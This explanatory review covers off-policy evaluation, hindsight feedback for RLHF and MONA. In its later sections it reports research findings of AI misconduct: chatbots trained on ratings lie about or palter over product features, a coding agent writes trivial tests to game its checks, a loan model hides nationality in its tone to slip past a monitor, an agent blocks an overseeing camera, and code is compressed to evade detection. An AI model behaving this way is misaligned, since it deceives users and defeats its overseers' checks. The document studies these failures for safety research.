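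A log reflects the period when it was collected. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of music streaming, where people's tastes vary by season and between weekdays and weekends.

Suppose listeners accept a service's suggestions 10% of the time on weekdays and 24% at weekends. A log with equal numbers of suggestions from each day of the week gives an average of 14%, which is a poor forecast for next Saturday. Shimizu and colleagues multiply the usual importance weight by a second weight. Records that share a chosen feature with the target date get a second weight of 1 divided by the fraction of the log with that feature, and the rest get zero. If the feature is falling on a weekend, the matching records make up two-sevenths of the log, so their second weight is 3.5 and the estimate for Saturday is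 24%.

The method also uses a prediction model for changes that the calendar feature doesn't capture, such as a gradual loss of interest in a genre. The estimate is right on average if the model predicts the size of the change correctly, even if it gets the level wrong. A narrower feature, such as "Saturdays in December", gives a closer match but leaves fewer records. No feature of past dates helps much with a change that has never happened, such as the arrival of a new competitor.

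### Choosing an estimator without the answer

With so many repairs available, an analyst may have ten estimates of the same policy's value that disagree. If nobody has used the policy, the analyst has no record of its outcomes to check them against, unlike a weather forecaster, who can test competing models on days that weren't used to build them.

One substitute scores functions that predict a patient's total future reward from each state. It squares the gap between each prediction and the reward at the next step plus the next prediction. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why this can favour the wrong function when the next state depends on chance. For example, suppose half of all patients improve after a day and then recover, which is worth 100, while the other half get worse and die, which is worth 0.

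| | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 50 | 60 |
| After improving | 100 | 75 |
| After getting worse | 0 | 25 |
| Average squared gaps, added over both steps | 2,500 | 1,350 |

The wrong function gets the better score because its predictions jump less. The correct predictions have to jump from 50 to 100 or to 0, because the first day decides what happens, and the score counts the square of that jump as error.

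Van der Laan and colleagues multiply each gap by the difference between two candidates' predictions for that state, instead of squaring it, then average the results over records not used to fit the candidates. Good and bad luck on the first day then cancel out. In the example, the correct function scores 0 and the wrong one scores 725 per patient. With more than two candidates, the method compares each one with every other, applies a penalty that depends on how far apart the two are, and picks the candidate whose worst score is lowest.

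The method was competitive with an earlier tournament on two sets of benchmark tasks and often more accurate on one of them, a simulated hopping robot. Its guarantees are relative to the best available candidate, so if all the candidates are bad, the winner will be too. The guarantees also hold only if the way the target policy moves between states meets a technical condition or the analyst has a good estimate of the visit ratios.

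Off-policy estimates can also mislead when an analyst uses them to choose among policies, because the highest estimate is usually too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Policies that rarely match the logged actions have the noisiest estimates, so they are especially likely to rank first by luck. The analyst should set aside part of the log before comparing policies and use it only to evaluate the winner.

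### The AI Clinician

Many of these problems came up in a dispute over a program for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the program, which recommends doses of both.

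According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), the program learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. It divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. In each state it could choose from 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluids with one of five levels of vasopressors. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers used the records to estimate how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another, then found the best policy with Howard's policy iteration.

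Komorowski and colleagues reported that the program's policy had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors'. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the program's. Imperial College London announced the result in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

Gottesman and colleagues had raised doubts about this kind of evidence a few months earlier, using a similar policy and data from the same source. Komorowski and two of his co-authors also helped write that paper. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour blocks, against 13 for patients in general, so the estimate relied on a few unusually short stays. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

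One weighted estimator ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy. The only patients who matched that policy were those who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. An estimate based on a model of how patients move between states was also implausible. It was about 70, although saving every patient would have been worth only about 50 for stays of average length.

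Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that a policy must be good if patients do best when their doctors follow it. They plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but they found the same pattern for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses tends to match the doses given to patients who were likely to survive anyway. This seriously weakens the finding from the separate group of patients, although the test didn't use the AI Clinician itself.

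Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticized the published program, pointing out that its developers had repeated the learning process 500 times and kept the policy with the highest estimated value. If 500 policies were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest estimate would be about three standard errors too high. The 500 runs used the same patients' data, so the actual overestimate was probably smaller.

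They also noted that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 runs. They argued that deaths in hard cases barely affected the program's score, because the evaluation gave almost no weight to patients who died after treatment the program would not have recommended. When they rebuilt the program, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

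Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the rebuilt program differed from the original because Jeter's team had used 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They added that a single patient proves little. Their reply is a fair answer to the example.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimator's score for the no-drug policy was meaningless because it was based on only the healthiest patients. They argued that their own program couldn't be benefiting in the same way, since it gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. This shows that the program wasn't simply withholding drugs. But they also conceded that the estimator can give a very misleading score when few patients' treatment matches the policy, and the program's own score came from the same estimator.

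They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the program's preferred action more than 5% of the time. That rules out highly unusual recommendations in those states, but it doesn't ensure that many patients' treatment matched the program's choices from start to finish. Even if doctors agreed with the program half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would match over 13 blocks. The researchers' model also predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, close to the actual 22.5%. This supports the model's account of what doctors did, but it is much weaker evidence about a policy that doctors didn't follow.

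Both sides agreed that the program was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that needed prospective testing, on new cases as they arise, before clinical use. The 2023 experiment measured how the program's recommendations affected doctors' prescribing in 24 patient scenarios. Only a clinical trial can show whether more patients survive when doctors follow the recommendations.

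### A precise estimate of the wrong reward

Jeter and colleagues objected to the reward as well as the estimates. They wanted to reward the program for keeping blood pressure at a healthy level too. Komorowski and colleagues answered that survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments aimed at short-term measurements have sometimes reduced survival. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, likewise warn that a program rewarded only for blood pressure might cause lasting harm by giving too much vasopressor.

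Off-policy evaluation can't settle this argument. Imagine two dosing policies and a log with none of the faults described so far.

| | Blood pressure on target | Alive after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Higher doses | 90% | 70% |
| Lower doses | 75% | 78% |

If the log records only blood pressure, the analyst will correctly estimate 90% and 75% and recommend the higher doses, which kill more people. None of the usual checks would catch this. Importance weights and effective sample sizes depend only on the probabilities of actions, so they would be the same whatever the reward was. A tournament between estimators would score them against the recorded reward, so it would pick the one that best predicts blood pressure.

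If the log also records survival, the analyst can apply the same weights to that column and discover the conflict, but the calculation doesn't determine which column should count. Survival at 90 days is also an incomplete measure, because a reward of +100 for every survivor gives full recovery and permanent disability the same value.

Often the log contains the outcome that people care about for only some of the cases. An online shop sees clicks at once but may wait weeks to learn about purchases. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, combine the plentiful *secondary reward* with the scarce *target reward*. Their method predicts the target reward from the secondary one and then corrects the prediction wherever the target reward is known. They use it to train policies, but the same steps can estimate a purchase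 rate:

1. Out of 1,000 visitors, 300 click. A model predicts that 40% of people who click will buy, which gives a purchase rate of 12%.
2. The shop knows the final result for a random 200 of these visitors. Of those, 70 clicked and 21 bought something, but the model predicted 28 purchases.
3. The correction is (21 − 28) / 200 = −3.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 8.5%.

If 30% of people who click do buy, the right answer is 9%. Using only the 200 known results would have given 10.5%, because that group happened to contain too many clickers. Takehi and colleagues report that their method learned better policies than existing methods did on simulated and real data.

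The method assumes that whether the shop observes the target reward depends only on what it knows about the visitor beforehand. Star ratings may well violate this assumption, since people who loved or hated a product are probably more likely to rate it. Someone also has to choose the target reward. A shop that chooses purchases will get a better estimate of purchases, but that estimate will still count goods that customers later return.

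## Does feedback given after the outcome correct a misspecified reward?

Off-policy evaluation can measure the wrong reward precisely. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the quantity that training increases and what designers or users want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can create this mismatch because people usually rate an answer as soon as they read it. When they rate advice, this *foresight feedback* depends on how they expect the advice to turn out. *Hindsight feedback* comes from people who already know how the advice turned out.

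Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that under foresight feedback a model can earn a higher rating either by giving advice that leads to better results or by making people expect better results than they will get.

### How a rosier prediction earns a higher rating

Suppose a shopper needs a TV with 8K resolution, but the description of the cheapest TV doesn't give its resolution. Buying a TV is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving the shop is worth 0. About 30% of TVs like this one have 8K.

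An honest chatbot tells her that it doesn't know whether the TV has 8K, so she leaves. A less honest chatbot tells her that the TV has 8K, and she believes this with 95% confidence. She expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and gives the chatbot a high rating. On average, the purchase is really worth 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. Training on immediate ratings would therefore favour the false claim.

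Liang and colleagues define two values that differ only in whose beliefs they use:

foresight value = the user's expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = the user's expected utility, given what a world model predicts

A *world model* is a program that predicts the results of actions. Its predictions must not depend on what the chatbot said, which developers can ensure by leaving the conversation out of its input. If the world model uses the correct odds, the false claim then has a foresight value of 0.90 and a hindsight value of −0.40. The chatbot can still raise the hindsight value by helping the shopper choose a better TV. Despite its name, hindsight value is an expected value, so developers can estimate it without waiting for a real outcome.

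### Training on simulated outcomes

Letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be slow and often unethical. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the consequences, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. A shopper visits two online shops, each with a chatbot and three options. The chatbots can see the features of each product, but the shopper has to ask about them.
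2. The shopper buys something or leaves.
3. A world model simulates the result, such as whether the TV turns out to have 8K.
4. An evaluator who knows the conversations and the results chooses the better shop.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer that the evaluator preferred.

The evaluator receives some of the facts under *partial hindsight*, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement, and all of them under *oracle hindsight*. In the main experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B acted as shopper, world model and evaluator, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

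Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model removes the incentive to mislead, because nothing the chatbot says can change the model's predictions. This is true of how the chatbot words its answers, but the chatbot still influences which product the shopper buys. If the world model wrongly assumes that every TV with a missing description has 8K, training will reward the chatbot for recommending those TVs.

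### A guarantee about waiting long enough

Some consequences take a long time to appear, so Liang and colleagues also prove a result about an evaluator who sees only the first N steps after the conversation. Compare the results of two pieces of advice. The difference that the evaluator sees can depart from the full difference by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the largest possible error is 9 when N is 0. It falls to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

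The theorem then assumes that the evaluator chooses between two results with a probability that depends on the difference in their value:

probability of preferring the first = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference))

A higher β means a more consistent evaluator. If β is 1 and the true difference is 1, an evaluator who saw everything would prefer the better result 73% of the time. For an evaluator who saw only 20 steps, that rate could be anywhere from 48% to 89%, and for one who saw 50, it must be between 72% and 74%.

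The proof assumes bounded rewards, discounting, and an evaluator who sees what happens and values it as the user would. It doesn't account for a world model that predicts the wrong events, so it supports waiting longer before giving feedback but doesn't show that simulating later events is accurate.

### Shopping with a chatbot

In the simulated marketplace, each shopper had one absolute requirement and preferred to pay less. *True utility* was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a product that met the requirement, it was the lowest price of any option that did so, divided by the price paid. A shopper who needed an 8K TV and paid $1,860 when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

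Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b, a small language model, using either PPO or DPO. With PPO, the model keeps generating new answers and learns from a reward model's scores, while with DPO it learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. Ratings in this table run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
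| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable, yet the ratings were almost perfect. A chatbot that persuaded every shopper to leave would have scored 0, and hindsight training scored only slightly higher. It worked nearly as well when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which supports the argument that the world model needn't be very accurate. In two other simulated settings, choosing restaurants and online courses, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised true utility.

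*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by most of the same team, examined what the chatbots trained on immediate feedback told shoppers. When the chatbot had no information about a requested feature, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell what was true about the products but no longer reported it reliably.

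The training also increased *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the shopper's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards. A fact-checker would find nothing false in such advice, but an evaluator who knows the purchase went badly can mark it down without identifying the misleading sentence, which is an advantage of hindsight feedback. However, the follow-up measured the harm from immediate feedback and didn't test hindsight training again.

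### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues also tested trained chatbots on 200 people in the United States. Each person worked through one of ten shopping scenarios with a version of Llama-3-8b trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The *regret rate* measures how often buyers returned it.

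| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots, and might have chosen the harmful one. People often let results sway their ratings even when they learn nothing new from them, but here they learned whether the chatbot had told them the truth, so most of the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 looks justified.

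The effects of training also carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues ran standard tests of made-up claims, flattery and privacy on versions of Llama-3-8b that they had fine-tuned only on the marketplace.

| | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting made-up answers (HaluEval) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Detecting made-up summaries (HaluEval) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
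| Avoiding made-up claims, average of four tasks (TrustLLM) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Shifting answers to suit the user, lower is better (TrustLLM) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to reveal private information (TrustLLM) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

On HaluEval, most of the gap between the two kinds of training arose because immediate feedback made the model worse. Hindsight training improved on the original model more clearly on TrustLLM. Liang and colleagues report these scores without margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

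### What simulated shoppers leave out

A language model made every comparison used for training. To check it, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time. Majority votes also hide how much the people disagreed.

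Two more recent papers give further reasons to be cautious about simulated users. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that language models asked to play students with a particular misconception tended to solve the problem again after any feedback, even if it didn't address the misconception. More capable models did this more. Simulated shoppers might likewise reason better than real ones, in which case tests that use them would understate how easily a chatbot can mislead people. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated interviews and concludes that simulated tests can rank models but can't estimate the size of the differences between them. The experiment with 200 people is therefore important as independent evidence that hindsight training helps.

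The marketplace was also an unusually easy place to use hindsight, because each shopper had a single firm requirement and the product description usually showed whether the TV met it. It is much harder to predict whether the TV will still work in five years, or whether a career change will make someone happy. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for consequences that unfold over several stages.

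Even in the marketplace, partial hindsight did not reveal some harms. In one case, the shop had two dishwashers with adjustable racks, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, so the shopper bought it. An evaluator who knows only that this dishwasher has adjustable racks will be satisfied, although the shopper paid $180 too much. Calculating her hindsight regret requires information about the dishwashers she didn't buy. Oracle hindsight includes that information, but real customers seldom have it.

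Other harms may never become visible. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI system does. In one example, an agent installs a driver on a computer and can hide the error messages, so the rater sees a clean log and has to guess whether anything went wrong. If the error never causes a problem that the user notices, a rating given a year later will be as mistaken as one given immediately. A simulator could reveal the hidden messages only if its designers thought to include them.

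### When the lucky option wins

Hindsight feedback can also introduce an error that well-informed foresight would avoid. Suppose one piece of advice always produces a result worth 1. Another produces 1.1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.01

The sure option is clearly better. But if evaluators see one result from each and pick the higher, they will choose the risky option 90% of the time. The error comes from counting the comparisons, which gives a loss of 11 the same weight as a gain of 0.1. It isn't outcome bias, because the evaluators' judgements are accurate: 1.1 is more than 1. Collecting more comparisons would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

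Averaging numerical scores avoids this, because each disaster counts in proportion to its size. After 100 results, the risky option's average will typically be within about 0.33 of −0.01, well below 1. Small samples can still mislead, since five results have a 59% chance of including no disaster.

The scores also have to reflect the size of the loss. On a scale from 1 to 5, evaluators might give 5 to a result of 1.1, 4 to a result of 1, and 1 to the disaster. The risky option would then average 4.6, which is higher than the sure option's 4.

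Inconsistent evaluators can produce a better ranking than careful ones. If they overlook the small difference between 1.1 and 1 often enough, the rare disasters, which they never overlook, will decide the ranking. The risky option comes out ahead only if they choose 1.1 over 1 more than about 56% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.56 is just over one half.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains the general pattern in terms of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. Fitting a model to numerical scores by least squares recovers expected utility instead.

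The main example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Comparisons therefore train the chatbot to leave the grants out, even though the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it. Luck also fits the definition of hidden context. The one result in ten that ends in disaster is outweighed by the other nine, just as the poorer students' preferences are outweighed by those of the majority.

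Comparisons and expected utility give the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, apart from some unusual distributions. The sure and risky options don't meet this condition because only the risky one varies. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the expected-utility ranking from comparisons alone. If the −10 were 0.5, for example, the risky option would still win 90% of comparisons, but its expected value would be 1.04, making it the better choice. The comparison data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm could tell them apart. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting rules, adds that a Borda count can reject an option that beats every other head to head.

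Liang and colleagues define hindsight value in RLHS as an average over possible outcomes, but they train on comparisons, which don't always rank advice by that average. Luck played little part in their marketplace, so their experiments couldn't show whether this mismatch matters.

A fairly simple remedy is to run the same advice through a simulator many times and have evaluators compare average results instead of single ones. The risky option would then win only if every run avoided the disaster, which happens 48% of the time with seven runs and 35% with ten. Real outcomes can't be averaged like this, because each customer's purchase happens only once.

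### Rescoring an agent's actions

Developers also use hindsight to train *agents*, language models that use tools to complete tasks over many steps. An agent might take 20 actions to book a flight and then receive only the feedback that the booking failed. The usual training methods reward or penalise the whole attempt, even though most of the actions may have been fine.

Several methods from 2026 use *hindsight self-distillation* to find out which actions to change. The same model acts as both teacher and student:

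1. The agent attempts the task, and the program records every action and result.
2. The teacher sees the history up to an action, plus what happened afterwards or a written correction based on it.
3. The student sees only the history up to that action.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

An agent might type a certain search with probability 0.20, but only 0.05 once it can see that the search found nothing. In *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, ln(0.05 / 0.20) ≈ −1.39, to make the search less likely in future. They also give more weight to the steps where seeing the result changes the probabilities most, though they note that this change doesn't measure how much a step contributed to the final result.

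*HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has the model read a complete failed attempt, pick up to three faulty steps and write a correction for each. Mistakes often become visible only several steps later, so the step where the failure appears may not be the one that needs changing. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the teacher the result brought only modest gains by itself. It also trains the model to predict how the environment will respond to each action. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to advise a larger one whose weights can't be changed.

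All four papers compare their methods with GRPO, which attempts each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average.

| | Model trained | Test | Gain over GRPO, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Shopping on a simulated website | 18.8 (from 56.4% to 75.2%) |
| Yeo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Multi-step function calls | 10.3 (from 31.6% to 41.9%) |
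| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Customer service | 4.1 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, advising Gemini or Claude | Multi-step function calls | 4.2 to 6.4 |

These are substantial gains, but the models are small and the tests differ, so the figures don't show which method is best. The methods also address a narrower problem than RLHS does. They help identify, during training, which actions led to the recorded result, but they don't change the test's criteria for success.

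### Keeping later facts out of earlier decisions

In all four methods, the student never sees the result, so the finished agent doesn't depend on information it won't have. But the teacher's preferences can reflect facts that nobody could have known when the decision was made. At Quiet Pond, for example, a teacher who knows where the wheel stopped will favour the gamble when it pays and the sure $200 when it doesn't.

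Suppose the teacher always gives a 90% probability to the option that turns out better. The student can't see the wheel, so under a common training objective it learns the average of the teacher's log odds, which is 0.8 × ln 9 − 0.2 × ln 9 ≈ 1.32. It then gambles about 79% of the time when it should always gamble, which loses it about $8 per offer. The result would be worse if training corrected only the failures, because every lost gamble would teach the student to take the $200 and only ordinary rewards could pull it back toward gambling.

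Agrawal and colleagues explicitly guard against this. Their system may use later events to explain a failure, but the corrected advice must rely only on information available at the time of the original decision. If a booking failed because the agent guessed a passenger's identification number, the correction can be to look the number up first, which the agent could have done, but not to enter the right number from memory. Under this rule, the man at Quiet Pond would need no correction after an unlucky spin. The precaution may not fully work, because the teacher also sees the final score and some of the later results alongside the corrected advice.

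Agrawal and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that learning from every failure can make an adviser worse, because some failures would have happened whatever it recommended. Suppose corrections from preventable failures favour the useful advice 80% of the time, and corrections from unpreventable failures are neutral, favouring it 50% of the time. The adviser ends up giving the useful advice 67% of the time if half the corrections are neutral, and 75% of the time if a fifth are. As the adviser improves, preventable failures become rarer, so a growing share of the corrections are neutral.

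Agrawal and colleagues filter out unhelpful corrections by comparing how likely the larger model's recorded response was with and without the advice. They discard most corrections where the advice made little difference. This scored 2.5 to 4.9 points higher than discarding the same number at random.

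## When does rewarding outcomes make a misspecified reward worse?

Hindsight feedback stops a chatbot from being rewarded for raising false hopes, but it relies on the result being hard to fake. A system trained on results learns to do whatever raises the recorded score. If it can influence how people measure the result, waiting for the result gives it more ways to raise the score without doing better.

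*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks, such as flattering the user, from multi-step hacks, which need at least two actions. For example, a coding agent might write very easy tests and then a poor program that passes them. The tests would contain no errors and the program would pass them all, so someone who checked only the tests or only the pass rate could miss the problem.

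### Rewarding each step on its own

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

reward for this step + expected sum of all later rewards (possibly discounted)

An action can therefore be worth taking solely because it makes later rewards easier to get. This is how a chess program learns to sacrifice a piece and how a coding agent learns to write easy tests.

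Farquhar and colleagues propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, which instead maximises

immediate reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what follows. The overseer can be a person, a team or another AI model. Later rewards never count towards earlier actions, so the agent learns a long plan only if the overseer can see how each step helps.

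Suppose a coding agent can write easy or thorough tests, with these invented scores. The tests count for a tenth as much as the code, as in the MONA experiment.

| | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total | Programs that really work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 20% |
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 65% |

Ordinary training compares total rewards and favours easy tests. When MONA trains the agent to write tests, it compares only the 0.08 for easy tests with the 0.09 for thorough ones, so it favours thorough tests. The overseer only has to rate the easy tests slightly lower, which doesn't require discovering the trick.

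### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards in each setting and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem, then a program to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how well they covered the problem. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its programs scored highly in training but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Programs from MONA training scored lower in training but better on the separate tests. The model was prompted to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, so the size of the gain is weak evidence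 about a model that is already trying to code well.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to lend. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

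Ordinary training taught the model to hide information about an applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher more doubtfully. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. Changing only the nationality on each application sharply lowered its score. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change hardly affected its score.

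The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used hidden signals. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a small grid where a program earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the program is meant to score only once, but it can push in two boxes if it blocks the camera. Blocking the camera takes a few extra moves and earns nothing until the second box goes in. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block it, but MONA did not. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, though, the program had to plan further ahead to complete the task at all.

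*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a version with a neural network. After ordinary training, the program cheated in 91.5% of games. After MONA training, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. These figures come from data that the MONA team released, so they are not an independent replication.

The three experiments show that cutting the link to later rewards can remove a multi-step hack. They don't show how common such hacks are, because the researchers designed each setting to contain one.

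### An overseer who checks the result

MONA loses its benefit if approval depends on what happens. Another version of the loan experiment replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval. The model in training soon learned to use a tone that swayed the frozen copy, and nationality affected the loans again.

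A very good forecaster can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. The traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the application without knowing why it would score well.

Filan (2025) discussed this weakness in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. An overseer who can't foresee that an action will pay off has no reason to reward it. If the overseer foresees both the payoff and how the agent will get it, they can reject a bad method. The danger arises when the overseer foresees the payoff but not the method. Lindner thought this combination unlikely when people simply think a plan through, but Filan's example makes it seem fairly realistic. In the example, an AI system sets up a company and tells it to maximise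 profit, and the overseer can see that profits will follow but not how the company will make them.

### Plans the overseer can't appreciate

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't reliably learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

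They also prove two results about how MONA's performance depends on the overseer's approval. If the approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the future reward that a particular expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert but may fall short of the best policy.

An agent can still outperform its overseer, since it's often easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. Lindner said he often sees research proposals that he thinks are excellent but wouldn't have come up with himself. Filan pointed out that professional Go players took Move 37 seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

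Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often surprising plans are hacks. Suppose the overseer understands a plan worth 60, and ordinary training finds a strange one that scores 100. If the strange plan is genuine, it is worth 100, and if it is a hack, it does 100 worth of damage. With a probability p that it is a hack, its expected value is

100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 100 − 200p

This is more than 60 only if p is below 20%. For a game like Go, where the rules define winning exactly, p is close to zero and MONA would be a poor choice. MONA makes more sense for an agent told to earn money online, which might discover that fraud is profitable.

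In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor for hacks first, and did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. But they warned against using ordinary training to penalise whatever a weak monitor catches, because an agent that sends malicious code might learn to compress it so that the monitor no longer recognises it. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

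### Ties, shortcuts and weak overseers

Filan also questioned why MONA worked in the coding experiment. If the overseer rewarded only correctness, easy and thorough tests would score the same, and MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer thorough ones. Lindner replied that the AI overseer probably favoured more comprehensive tests without being told to, as a human might. He acknowledged that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The result therefore seems to depend partly on the overseer's unstated preference for thorough tests.

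MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the same experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect. This is plausible if each step is small, but a developer has to choose steps short enough for the overseer to judge.

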